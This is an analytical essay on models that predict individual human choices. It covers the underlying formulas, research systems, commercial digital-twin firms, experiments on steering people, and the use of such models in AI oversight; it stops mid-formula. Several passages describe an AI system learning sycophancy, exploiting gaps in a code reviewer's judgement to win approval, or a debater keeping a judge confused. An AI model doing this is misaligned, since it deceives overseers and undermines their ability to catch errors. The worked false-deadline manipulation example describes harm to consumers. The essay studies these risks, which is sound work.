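# Dual use of models that predict individual human choices

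## What these models are and how they are built

A choice model gives the probability of each option a person might choose, given a description of the person and the situation. This probability is written p(choice | person, situation). The description of the person can be a couple of numbers estimated from past behaviour, a set of survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. The situation can be a pair of gambles on a laboratory screen, two chatbot answers to compare, or a shop's offer. Economists and psychologists have fitted such models for decades, usually to one narrow type of choice at a time. Large language models widened the range of choices that can be modelled, because they accept text descriptions of almost any person and situation.

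Choice models are dual-use, meaning that the same capability can be used to help or to harm. A company can use a model's predictions to search for a message that will change what a customer does. A team that supervises an AI system can predict where a human reviewer will make mistakes and help the reviewer in time. How well either use works depends on exactly what the model predicts, which is easiest to see in a very small model.

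### A choice between two options

A common way to turn a person's preferences into probabilities is the softmax rule, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, present in this form:

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q_k)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta Q_i)}$$

Here $Q_k$ is the value of option $k$ to this person, and $\beta$, the "inverse temperature", sets how consistently the person picks the option they value more. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. When $\beta$ is large, they almost always pick the option they value more.

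Suppose Maria travels to work by train or by bus. The train is worth 2 to her, the bus is worth 1, and her $\beta$ is 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the model gives the train a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, and the bus 0.27. If her $\beta$ were 3, the train's probability would be 0.95. Her colleague Tom values the train at 1 and the bus at 1.5, so with a $\beta$ of 1 his probability of taking the train is 0.38.

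With only two options the rule simplifies. *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* gives the two-option version, which for Maria reads:

$$p(\text{train}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(Q_{\text{train}} - Q_{\text{bus}}))}$$

Only the difference between the values matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The general rule also works for long lists of options. *Predicting continuous outcomes* applies it to 101 options, one for each whole number from 0 to 100.

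### Groups, individuals and interventions

People use the phrase "predicting behaviour" for three different tasks, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at the others.

Population prediction means predicting the average or spread of a group. If 60 of 100 commuters take the train, a model that assigns 0.6 to every commuter is exactly right about the group and useless for telling Maria from Tom. Mistakes about individuals can also cancel out in a total. Aaru, a startup founded in 2024 that sells simulated populations, modelled nearly two million voters in New York's mayoral primary and, according to Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, came within 2,000 votes of the final count. That figure is compatible with a very large number of wrongly assigned votes. (Group forecasts fail too: Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese overview of the market,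 counts the 2024 general election among Aaru's misses.)

Individual prediction means predicting what one identified person will choose. Aaru's description of its method, *How a simulation works*, states that a simulation "does not claim to predict one person's next act". The company tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell but failed, despite decades of their public statements. Its cofounder Ned Koh told Roytburg that there was too much variance.

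A treatment effect is how much a message or other intervention changes the probability of a choice, compared with not using it. Anyone who wants to steer a person needs to know this effect, but a model can predict choice probabilities perfectly without including it. Suppose the rail company has years of records and a model that gives exactly the right probabilities for Maria (0.73) and Tom (0.38) on ordinary days. The company is now considering texting them a discount. The following three cases all fit its records.

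| | Ordinary day | With the text, case 1 | With the text, case 2 | With the text, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Tom | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The company should text Maria in the first case, Tom in the second, and neither in the third, where the text annoys Tom. The company can't find out which case holds by predicting ordinary days more accurately, because nobody received a text on those days.

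The problem turns up in practice. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied an experiment at the City University of New York, which sent students reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. They define the effect for students with characteristics $x$ as

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

where $Y(1)$ is 1 if the student would file on time after a reminder and $Y(0)$ is 1 if the student would file on time without one. Nobody ever observes both for the same student. A randomised trial gets round this by comparing similar students who did and did not get the reminder, which yields an average effect for that kind of student and never the effect for one student in particular.

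In the 2017 trial, with 25,167 students, reminding everyone raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the university had reminded only half of them. Choosing the half with the largest estimated effects would have raised filing from 36.5% to 41.2%. Choosing the half least likely to file, as many organisations do, would have raised it only to about 38.5%, less than choosing students at random. This is probably because students who were far from filing were hard to persuade by text message, while those close to filing needed only a reminder.

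Choice predictions can still be useful for steering people. The best policy in the study came from a simple model in which the reminder adds the same fixed amount to every student's log-odds of filing. This is the same as adding a constant to the value difference in the two-option softmax. If the constant were 0.6, a student at 5% would rise to about 9%, one at 50% to 65%, and one at 95% to 97%, so the policy prioritizes students near 50%. It needed accurate predictions of who would file without a reminder, plus one number from the trial, and it captured around 75% of the full benefit with half the reminders. The more flexible method, which estimated effects directly, captured about 68%. A good choice model therefore becomes much more useful for influencing people once its owner can also run experiments on them.

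The same gap exists in oversight. A model may correctly predict that a reviewer will approve a faulty piece of code, but predicting whether a warning would make her reject it requires estimating a treatment effect, which also takes an experiment.

### Four ways to build a choice model

The oldest approach is the cognitive model, a short set of equations about how people learn and decide, with a few numbers to fit for each person. A standard example from Wilson and Collins describes someone who plays slot machines with unknown odds. After each play the value of the chosen machine moves towards the reward $r$ just received:

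$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the value of a machine that starts at 0 and pays out 1 twice in a row rises to 0.3 and then to 0.51. Softmax turns the values into choice probabilities, so a player with $\beta$ at 3 would now pick this machine over an untried one with probability 0.82. The model describes each player with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a researcher looks for the pair that makes the player's actual choices most probable. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* uses the same procedure on people who decide how to divide money, with one number for how they weigh the other person's share and one for how consistently they choose. Such models need little data and are easy to interpret, but a model of slot-machine play can't predict how the same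 person picks a pension.

AI laboratories build a different kind in the course of training their systems. A reward model is a model trained on raters' choices to predict which output they would prefer, and the laboratory then uses it to train an AI system. Raters see a prompt with two outputs, A and B, and pick one. A neural network gives each output a score $r$, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s to rank things from paired comparisons, converts the scores into a probability:

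$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

This is the two-option softmax with $\beta$ set to 1. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give A a probability of 0.73, the same as for Maria's train. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A, which barely changes the scores, and 1.31 if the rater picked B, which leads to a larger correction.

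This formula has no term for the individual rater. A typical reward model pools the choices of all its raters, so it predicts what a sort of composite rater would choose. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) note in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* that pooling favours the most common preferences at the expense of minority and individual ones. Developers can make the predictions specific to each rater by adding the rater's identity or history to the input. Either way, a reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their preferences. One known consequence is sycophancy, which means telling users what they like to hear.

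A third method takes a general language model and continues its training on records of human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur this way in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, covering more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. They then trained an open model from Meta on these transcripts, counting its errors only on the words that recorded a participant's response, so that it learned to predict people and not the experimenters' instructions. The training left the original network unchanged and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original. It took about five days on a single graphics processor. Centaur calculates the probability of Maria's next choice from the text of her earlier ones, without using a number for her learning rate.

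Laboratory games cover only a small part of life, and Ye and colleagues trained their model, Chiron, on more varied material, such as questionnaires, essays and online posts. For individual prediction, they hid some of a person's answers and trained the model to recover them from the rest. For example, it might get someone's views on family and work and have to predict how that person rated cheating on taxes. At the same time, they trained the model on population prediction, using simulated respondents whose answers matched the published results of experiments. Giving each task its own training data is sensible because success at one implies little about success at the other.

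The last method requires no training on the person. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in a test or in training, and a digital twin is a simulated user built from one real person's data and meant to answer as that person would. In the best-known project, a Stanford team interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, according to Huxiu. The team put what each person said into a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. To turn a twin into a choice model in the strict sense, one can ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability that the language model assigns to each option.

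Twins, which model real people, are easy to confuse with invented characters. MatrAIx, a project led by Harvard and MIT, has generated 8.3 billion personas, each with 1,290 attributes, to test software on a wide range of simulated users. That is about one for every person alive, but none corresponds to a real person.

Predicting one person's choices is much easier to set up with a digital twin than with a cognitive model, which needs a controlled task, or with fine-tuning, which needs records from thousands of people. A twin needs a capable language model and enough text by or about the person, which an employer, a bank or an email provider often already has.

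### Who builds them and who pays

Universities and research institutes publish most of the open work. Centaur comes from Helmholtz Munich and many partners, including Google DeepMind, and Chiron comes from Peking University. AI laboratories routinely train reward models when making their products. A commercial market has also grown quickly, and most of what the public knows about the accuracy of its products comes from the sellers.

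Simile, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues from Stanford started in 2025, sells access to digital twins. Its website describes the goal as a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), the company interviewed 1,000 people for two hours each, built its core model from the results, and later added data from a few million more people through the pollster Gallup and other partners. CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 of the twins to study why patients do not take their medicine. Most of those twins are presumably based on much less data than a two-hour interview provides. Other clients include Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront. Customers pay partly by the number of agents they run. In July 2026 investors valued the firm at $2 billion.

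The company claims accuracy of between 85% and 99%, depending on the scenario and the population. According to its published account, it tested the model by comparing its responses with new answers from the people the company had interviewed. Park's pitch is that a client can "test out countless interventions", but a high score for predicting answers does not establish that the model can predict treatment effects.

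Aaru's customers mostly want to know about audiences. EY, a partner of Aaru, reports that the advertising group Interpublic uses Aaru's simulations to predict how audiences will respond before a campaign launches, and that the organisation Heartland Forward used them to gauge attitudes to AI across 20 states. When Accenture invested in Aaru in 2025, its executive Baiju Shah, who was also becoming an adviser to Aaru, said in a statement on Business Wire that Accenture's staff could now "simulate entire audiences in a matter of minutes". Aaru says it uses data including anonymised card transactions, visits to shops and other places, search demand and media use.

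Aaru's favourite evidence of its accuracy is a test in which EY asked it to recreate a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors without seeing the results. Aaru reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the real answers. In the survey, 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, while the simulation produced roughly 40%. Koh presents this difference as a success because, he says, only 20% to 30% of heirs actually stay. He may be right, but if both agreement and disagreement with the survey count as success, the test can hardly fail. A buyer would want Aaru to say in advance which result would count against it.

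The New York company millionways goes furthest towards selling predictions about individuals. Its model Thorsten-4, launched on 12 November 2026, builds a profile of a person from interview transcripts, emails or chats and simulates how they might respond in different scenarios. *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the company offers the model for executive hiring, sales, customer service and trading based on the language of corporate earnings calls. The company claims 90% predictive accuracy, but that figure means little without the base rate. If nine complaints in ten never escalate, a program that always predicts "will not escalate" is also 90% accurate. The company also gives conflicting descriptions of the model, saying in its launch announcement that it predicts intent and on its research page that it does not infer intent.

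### One prediction, two uses

Sales provides a simple example of dual use. Suppose a model infers from a buyer's emails that she is worried that a product will be hard to install. As MoveTheNeedle.news points out, the seller could explain more clearly or use the worry to pressure her into a decision. Both replies involve personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient.

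The explanation would be persuasion, which changes beliefs or choices by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. The pressure could become manipulation, which changes them by deception, or by exploiting a weakness in a way that bypasses the person's judgement. A false claim that the offer ends tonight would be manipulation. A true message might be too, if the seller timed it for the hour when the model predicts that she is too tired to think it over. The choice model gives the probability that she signs but doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, so a program that searches for the message with the highest probability will select it whether it gives a good reason or tricks her.

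The protective use concerns a different group, overseers, who rate, review or approve the outputs or actions of an AI system. They include people whose ratings train a reward model and engineers who sign off on code that an AI agent wrote. An overseer error is a judgement that differs from the one the overseer would reach with full information and enough time. The standard is the overseer's own considered view, so a reviewer with unusual tastes is not in error merely for disagreeing with colleagues.

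Suppose a model predicts that an engineer will approve a certain code change with probability 0.9. That prediction alone doesn't show whether approval would be a mistake, since the change may be fine. Detecting a likely error also requires an estimate of what she would decide if she had an afternoon and all the relevant files. With both estimates, her employer could show her the line she is about to miss, or send the change to a second reviewer. But anyone who wanted to get bad code past her could use the same estimates to choose which changes to submit, and an AI system trained to win her approval could learn to exploit the difference between the two estimates without anyone planning it.

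Some people expect choice models to be used mainly for manipulation, because the organisations with the most personal data and the most chances to test messages also profit from steering people. Others expect them mainly to strengthen oversight, because overseers make systematic errors that a model can learn and a timely warning can correct. Sceptics think the models are too weak for either purpose. They can cite a study, covered in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

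## The view that they mainly serve manipulation

People who expect manipulation to prevail point to the profit motive and to systematic weaknesses in human judgement. Skladany (2025), a law professor at Penn State, responds to these weaknesses with an unusually strict proposal. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, he calls on lawmakers to keep research on them out of AI training data altogether.

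The ban would cover neuroscience and behavioural economics, including research on framing (people choose differently when the same options are worded differently) and loss aversion (people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains). Skladany calls such exclusions "datarails", after the guardrails that developers put on a model's outputs.

Skladany thinks guardrails work especially badly against manipulation. A request for bomb-making instructions is easy to recognise, yet a hacker got them out of ChatGPT by proposing a game. Manipulation may consist of many messages that each look harmless, like fake news that mixes a few repeated falsehoods into mostly accurate reporting. If a filter can't recognise the harmful output, it seems safer to keep the knowledge behind it out of the training data, which a laboratory can check before using. He expects companies to exploit this knowledge because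 they already do. Game designers, for example, keep people playing with bonuses that arrive at unpredictable intervals.

AI laboratories may object that a trained model can't unlearn what it has learned. Skladany calls this a smoke screen, since retraining is expensive but possible. He gives more weight to the objection that a model could identify human weaknesses by itself from the way people talk to each other, but he treats this as a future possibility and no excuse for inaction.

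For choice models it has already happened. Centaur learned from records of people's choices, and a much smaller network, described below, picked up exploitable habits without reading a word of psychology. A ban on textbooks would miss both. It would also hamper protective uses, since a program that warns reviewers about a bias has to know about the bias. (Skladany would allow exceptions for some medical and educational systems.)

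### Profiles and feedback loops

Skladany writes mostly about weaknesses that everyone shares, while others worry more about models of particular people. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* quotes Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, who compares psychological warfare to hacking and says the attacker has to "identify cognitive biases and then exploit them". A choice model fitted to one person could automate the first step, identifying that person's biases.

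*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised models but concedes that they gain "powerful capabilities for manipulation". Traditional advertising has to appeal to a broad audience, whereas a model of one user can find the argument or emotional appeal that this user is least likely to resist. The paper also describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what a user wants towards something commercially or politically valuable, and then satisfies the new preference. Asking users whether they got what they wanted would not reveal this manipulation.

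Tools for profiling people are already public. Ye and colleagues have posted online a model called Chiron, which they trained to estimate anxiety and depression from people's writing and to identify a mental-health condition from someone's everyday tweets. Its psychological estimates correlate with people's own reports at 0.39 on average. This is higher than for the general language models in their comparison but leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained, so a seller who relied on it would often target a weakness that the customer doesn't have.

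Rosenberg (2026), in *AIs are not Jobs-ian bicycles of the mind*, argues that the danger comes from assistants that adapt their persuasion in real time. Rosenberg, the chief scientist of the company Unanimous AI, expects people to wear assistants in glasses and earbuds that see what they see and talk to them all day. Someone who sends a customer a letter makes one guess about what will work, whereas a talking assistant can try an argument, observe the reaction and adjust. Rosenberg writes that it "forms a feedback control loop around the human user". He adds that a sponsor could pay for the influence, and that the wearer would have trouble noticing because the same voice also gives useful advice.

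Tech Policy Press' *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* summarizes this view as "behavioral data becomes prediction, prediction becomes manipulation". The claim that prediction becomes manipulation needs an argument, because predicting a choice and changing it are different tasks.

### From prediction to steering

The argument is short. The situation in which a person chooses often includes a message $m$, such as an advert, a reminder or a chatbot's reply. Whoever controls the message can ask the choice model about every candidate and send the best one:

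$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} \; p(\text{target choice} \mid \text{person}, m)$$

Here $M$ is the set of messages the sender is willing to use, and $m^*$ is the one that makes the target choice most probable.

Suppose the rail company wants Maria, the commuter from the earlier examples, to buy an annual pass, which would earn it a $100 profit. It considers three framings of the offer. For each framing, the model estimates the difference between how much she would value buying the pass and not buying it after reading the offer. The two-option softmax with $\beta$ at 1 turns that difference into the probability that she buys.

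| Message | Value difference | Probability that she buys | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the price and what the pass covers | −1.0 | 0.27 | $27 |
| Adds, truthfully, that she would have saved $260 last year | −0.2 | 0.45 | $45 |
| Adds, falsely, that the price goes up at midnight | 0.4 | 0.60 | $60 |

The program sends the third message. If the company removes false statements from $M$, the program sends the second, and the company gives up $15 in expected profit. The formula doesn't measure whether the pass is good for Maria. If she is about to start working from home, the message about last year's savings is still true and still has the highest expected profit of the honest messages, and she ends up with a pass she hardly uses. Protecting her requires choosing $M$ with her interests in mind or giving the program a different target.

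A company could find the midnight message without a choice model, by trying all three on real customers. But a language model can write ten thousand versions, and a choice model can score them before any customer sees one. (How much it helps to fit the message to Maria in particular, and not just to commuters in general, is a separate and disputed question.)

In a conversation, the sender needs a rule for how to respond to each possible reply. Reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error, can search for such a rule. It needs far more attempts than real people would sit through, but a choice model can stand in for them.

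### A program trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, carried out this whole procedure. They trained a recurrent neural network, a type that keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict people's next choice in a simple task. Then they froze the network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary scored points whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they ran the adversary on real people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The predictive networks were tiny, with between three and ten units each according to the paper's supplement, while a modern language model has billions of parameters.

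In the first task, people chose 100 times between a left and a right square. If the chosen square held a reward, a smiling face appeared, worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares held rewards, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole task. Its goal was to get people to pick one side, the target, as often as possible.

The adversary exploited the fact that a reward on the side the person doesn't pick still counts towards the 25, even though the person never sees it. It began by rewarding the target side repeatedly. Once the network predicted that the person would stay there, the adversary used up the other side's rewards unseen. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target side more often. Some simulated people tended to try the other side once, get nothing and return to the target, so the adversary put the other side's reward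 on the trial right after they tried it.

The predictor learned from 484 people. Another 157 played against the adversary and chose the target side on 70% of trials, although both sides had the same number of rewards. The network that imitated humans chose it on 76.4%, so the effect was weaker with real people. An accurate model of people also mattered. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a textbook learning rule, and tested it on the same network, the rate was only 58.1%.

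The second task measured lapses of attention by having people press the space bar for one kind of shape and hold back for another. Of the 350 trials, 90% called for a press, and the adversary could only decide where to place the remaining 35. It spread them out but put more towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The team trained the predictor on 770 people and tested the adversary on another 139, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Both groups exclude anyone with 32 or more errors. The adversary received no information about the individual player, so its effect came entirely from a weakness that people share. A reviewer who approves hundreds of routine outputs in a row may well have the same weakness, and anyone who controls the order of the queue could exploit it.

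The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds a person received 20 units and decided how much to hand to a trustee. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee gave back as much of it as it liked. For training data, 232 people played against a trustee that repaid at random. The team then trained two adversaries to play the trustee:

- MAX aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, sharply less once people trusted it, and nothing in the last round. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee.
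- FAIR aimed to make both players' total earnings equal. If a person handed over 10 units, for example, FAIR would return about 10 of the resulting 30, which left each of them with about 20. With 155 people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either MAX or the random trustee.

So the method itself is dual-use, and only the target differs between MAX and FAIR. The random repayments also matter because they amount to a randomised trial of every level of repayment, so the network could learn how a repayment changes trust as well as how trusting people are.

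#### How much the predictor added

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task with the two squares and launched a competition to find out whether mathematical models are better than psychological principles for steering people's choices. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on a hunch that people enjoy patterns they can follow. Two of the researchers had watched colleagues try the task and repeatedly heard them say they had "figured out the logic". Their algorithm therefore gave rewards on the target side at regular, slowly lengthening intervals, and made the pattern less predictable for a while whenever someone left.

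According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of how the entry came about, people chose the target on 69.8% of trials. The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people under the same rule of 25 rewards per side. The 69.8% figure is practically the same as the trained adversary's 70%, though nobody tested the two in the same experiment.

It is unclear what the competition showed. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the model-based approach was the most successful, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their entry, which was based on a hunch, beat every other. The two findings may concern different tracks, since the competition had one for fixed schedules and another for schedules that adapt to the player.

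In this task, a trained model doesn't seem to influence people more than a good idea does. Its advantage is that Dezfouli and colleagues could apply the same method to three different tasks without having a good idea about any of them. For someone who wants to influence millions of people in thousands of situations, this is probably worth more than a few extra percentage points.

#### What the tasks leave out

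The experiment is strong evidence that a model that predicts choices can be used to build a working tool for steering them, but much weaker evidence about purchases or votes. Hardly anyone cares whether they click left or right, and each reward was worth a cent, so the 70% figure measures how far people move when they have no real preference. The adversary also controlled the actual rewards, which a seller relying on a clever message usually doesn't, and the players had no reviews to look up or competitor to switch to.

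The adversary had no data on its players beyond their moves in the game, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of personal profile that worries Wylie. The adversary also used no language, so the result may understate the effect in real life, where a chatbot can flatter, frighten and argue, and can try again later.

### Who gains from steering

Even if choice models were equally good at steering people and at catching overseers' mistakes, companies might invest mostly in steering because it pays them directly. In the annual pass example, the false deadline is worth $15 more per customer than the best honest message. With a million customers like Maria, that comes to $15 million, which the company receives as soon as they buy.

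Better oversight mostly prevents accidents, but the company that pays for it can't easily show that benefit in its accounts, and many of the people protected are not the company's customers. Skladany sees this pattern in social media, where companies could keep out nearly all videos of terrorism but earn more by spending less on moderation. He also thinks many AI laboratories regard safety work as a delay that helps their rivals. He contrasts pay packages of $100 million for individual AI developers with the $10 million in initial funding for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2024.

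Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) model the incentive mathematically in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. A platform repeatedly offers a user one product from its catalogue, and the user slowly learns how good the products are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and the platform uses AI to identify them. If the gloss wears off quickly, AI makes users better off, presumably because the platform gains little from a short-lived illusion and offers them good products instead. If the gloss lasts, the platform pushes glossy products and users end up worse off. A larger catalogue makes this worse because it contains more bad products with a lasting gloss.

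The incentive to manipulate customers depends on how soon they find out that a recommendation was bad. A diner knows by the end of the meal that a recommended restaurant is bad, but someone with a bad pension plan may not find out for thirty years.

The incentive argument is less convincing when the company itself suffers from poor oversight. A bank bears the consequences when its engineers approve faulty code from an AI agent, so it has a selfish reason to help them catch the faults. The argument applies best to harms to outsiders.

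### When people believe an AI has predicted them

A company may not need an accurate model to influence people. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people choose differently because they believe an AI has already predicted their choice. They turned Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from philosophy, into a game with real money. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted the participant would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants read in the instructions that the contents were final before they chose.

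Taking both boxes earns a dollar more than taking only B, whatever B contains. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may see taking only B as a sign that B is full. The "AI" didn't actually make predictions about anyone.

In the first study, with 200 people, 41% left the dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, 45% left it after a bare mention of an AI, compared with 15.3% for a random generator. Another group first chatted with a language model that asked about their attitude to risk. The model had instructions to make them feel understood and to end by hinting that it knew what they would do. In this group 42% left the dollar, so the chat did not raise the share above that for a bare mention.

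Naito and Shirado put the loss in earnings at between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on what the AI "predicts". About 43% of people in the AI groups gave up the dollar. When box B is full, each of them loses $1 out of $4, which lowers average earnings across everyone by about 11%. When B is empty, they lose everything they could have earned, so the average loss is about 43%. Both figures are measured against a group in which everyone takes both boxes, so they overstate the effect of the AI, since some people gave up the dollar even with a random wheel.

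Participants probably did not calculate which choice would earn more. If the AI is right with probability $q$, someone who treats their choice as a sign of its prediction expects $3q$ dollars from taking only B and $1 + 3(1 - q)$ dollars from taking both. Taking only B has the higher expected payoff only if $q$ is above two-thirds, and participants on average put the AI's accuracy at 62% to 63%. Those who took only B gave similar estimates to those who took both.

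A third study asked 303 people about hypothetical everyday situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, and they can now accept or decline another interview. Across three such scenarios, people gave up a free gain, such as the other interview, in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had. The effect clearly isn't specific to AI, since it also appeared with human experts.

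These results support the worry about manipulation in an odd way, because they show that someone can influence people just by claiming to have a choice model. An employer that claimed it could predict which staff would look for other jobs might discourage some of them from looking, even if the claim were false.

### Levers and ways out

The most important reply to the manipulation view is that a model can predict a choice correctly without showing how to change it. Many predictors of behaviour, such as a customer's age or what they bought last year, are things a seller cannot change. A model can predict with near certainty that a diabetic will buy insulin next month, but no message will make much difference to whether they do.

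A company that searches through many messages will also tend to choose ones that the model overrates. Suppose it scores 1,000 messages that each have a 0.30 probability of persuading Maria, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top score will be about 0.46 on average, but the chosen message will still have only a 0.30 probability of persuading her. Dezfouli and colleagues discuss a related risk, that an adversary pushes the predictor into situations unlike any in its training data. They kept their networks small partly for this reason.

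Research on images offers an extreme example of a technique that works much better on a model than on people. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tiny changes to pictures pulled a neural network towards the intended answer on 85.3% of trials. People gave the intended answer on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

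This reply applies well to someone who only has a lot of personal data, but much less to a platform that can test its messages on thousands of randomly chosen users.

People can also learn from being tricked, leave, or ask someone else, and this can change which message is most profitable. Suppose the false deadline makes Maria 10 percentage points more likely to abandon the rail company, which would otherwise earn $200 in future profit from her. The lie then earns $15 now and loses an expected $20 later, so a company that counts future profit will prefer the honest message. She could also ask another company's assistant whether the price really goes up at midnight.

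How well people learn is less certain. In their last study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play the box game five times and showed them the result after each round. For half of them, the program always "predicted" both boxes, so anyone who took only B got nothing. The share who took only B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one, twice the rate with the random generator. Skladany recommends teaching people how AI can manipulate them, but in the earlier box studies, people with higher AI literacy were, if anything, more likely to give up the dollar. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to think that familiarity with AI is enough to protect people.

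It is much harder to leave an employer that sends manipulative messages than to stop buying from a shop that does. And when people make a decision only once or twice in their lives, such as buying a house, they learn from the experience too late for it to help them.

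## The view that they mainly strengthen oversight

An overseer may make the same kind of decision hundreds of times a week, and the employer usually has a record of each one. This gives a model much more to learn from than a decision like buying a house, which someone may make only once or twice in a lifetime. People who expect choice models to help mainly with oversight see these records as a good opportunity to find and correct systematic errors in the judgements that AI training depends on.

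Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that if people always answered questions about their values correctly, the only remaining uncertainty would be about the machine learning. But people have biases, gaps in their knowledge and limited time to think. For example, whether an injury counts as malpractice may depend on details of both medicine and law.

Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. Suppose five people rate each output of an AI system, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the system learns to produce more of whatever fools them.

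Real raters are somewhere in between. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority vote of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time, so many of them probably misjudged the same sentences.

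The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a research agenda on this problem, *Cognitive Science*, which lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. It also notes that auditors looking for rare failures find it hard to stay alert because nearly all the outputs they see are fine. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that evaluators usually start with beliefs about which answer is likely to be right.

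The agenda mostly poses questions, such as whether it helps for raters to discuss an output before rating it, and whether giving them more time is worth getting fewer ratings. Its closest idea to a choice model is to give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, which would require a simple model of each rater. The Alignment Project's *Cognitive science* uses the same agenda to invite applications to a fund of over £15 million. The fund shows that governments and other funders take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone has solved it.

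Irving and Askell saw how much an overseer's beliefs matter when they tried out debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. People stood in for the AI systems because machines could not yet debate well. In one informal trial about theoretical computer science, the judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never cleared up the misunderstanding, although that would have been easy. A good model of the judge's beliefs might have revealed the error, though a dishonest debater could have used the same model to keep the judge confused.

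### Reinterpreting feedback

A rating can be useful even if the overseer is wrong about what she is rating. In an early experiment, an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People judged it from video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. An ordinary reward model would learn from these ratings to give that position a high score.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose using a belief model, which represents what the overseer thinks the AI system did. If developers know that the overseer thought the system's hand was holding a ball when it was only hovering, they can treat her high rating as evidence that she likes holding, not as evidence that she likes hovering.

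The theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The true value of a behaviour $\xi$, which Lang and Forré call its return, is

$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle$$

Here $\lambda(\xi)$ lists how strongly each feature is present in what the system actually did, and $R$ lists how much the overseer values each feature. The angle brackets mean that one multiplies each feature's strength by its value and adds up the results. But the overseer only has an observation $o$, such as a video clip, and she rates what she believes it shows:

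$$G_O(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle$$

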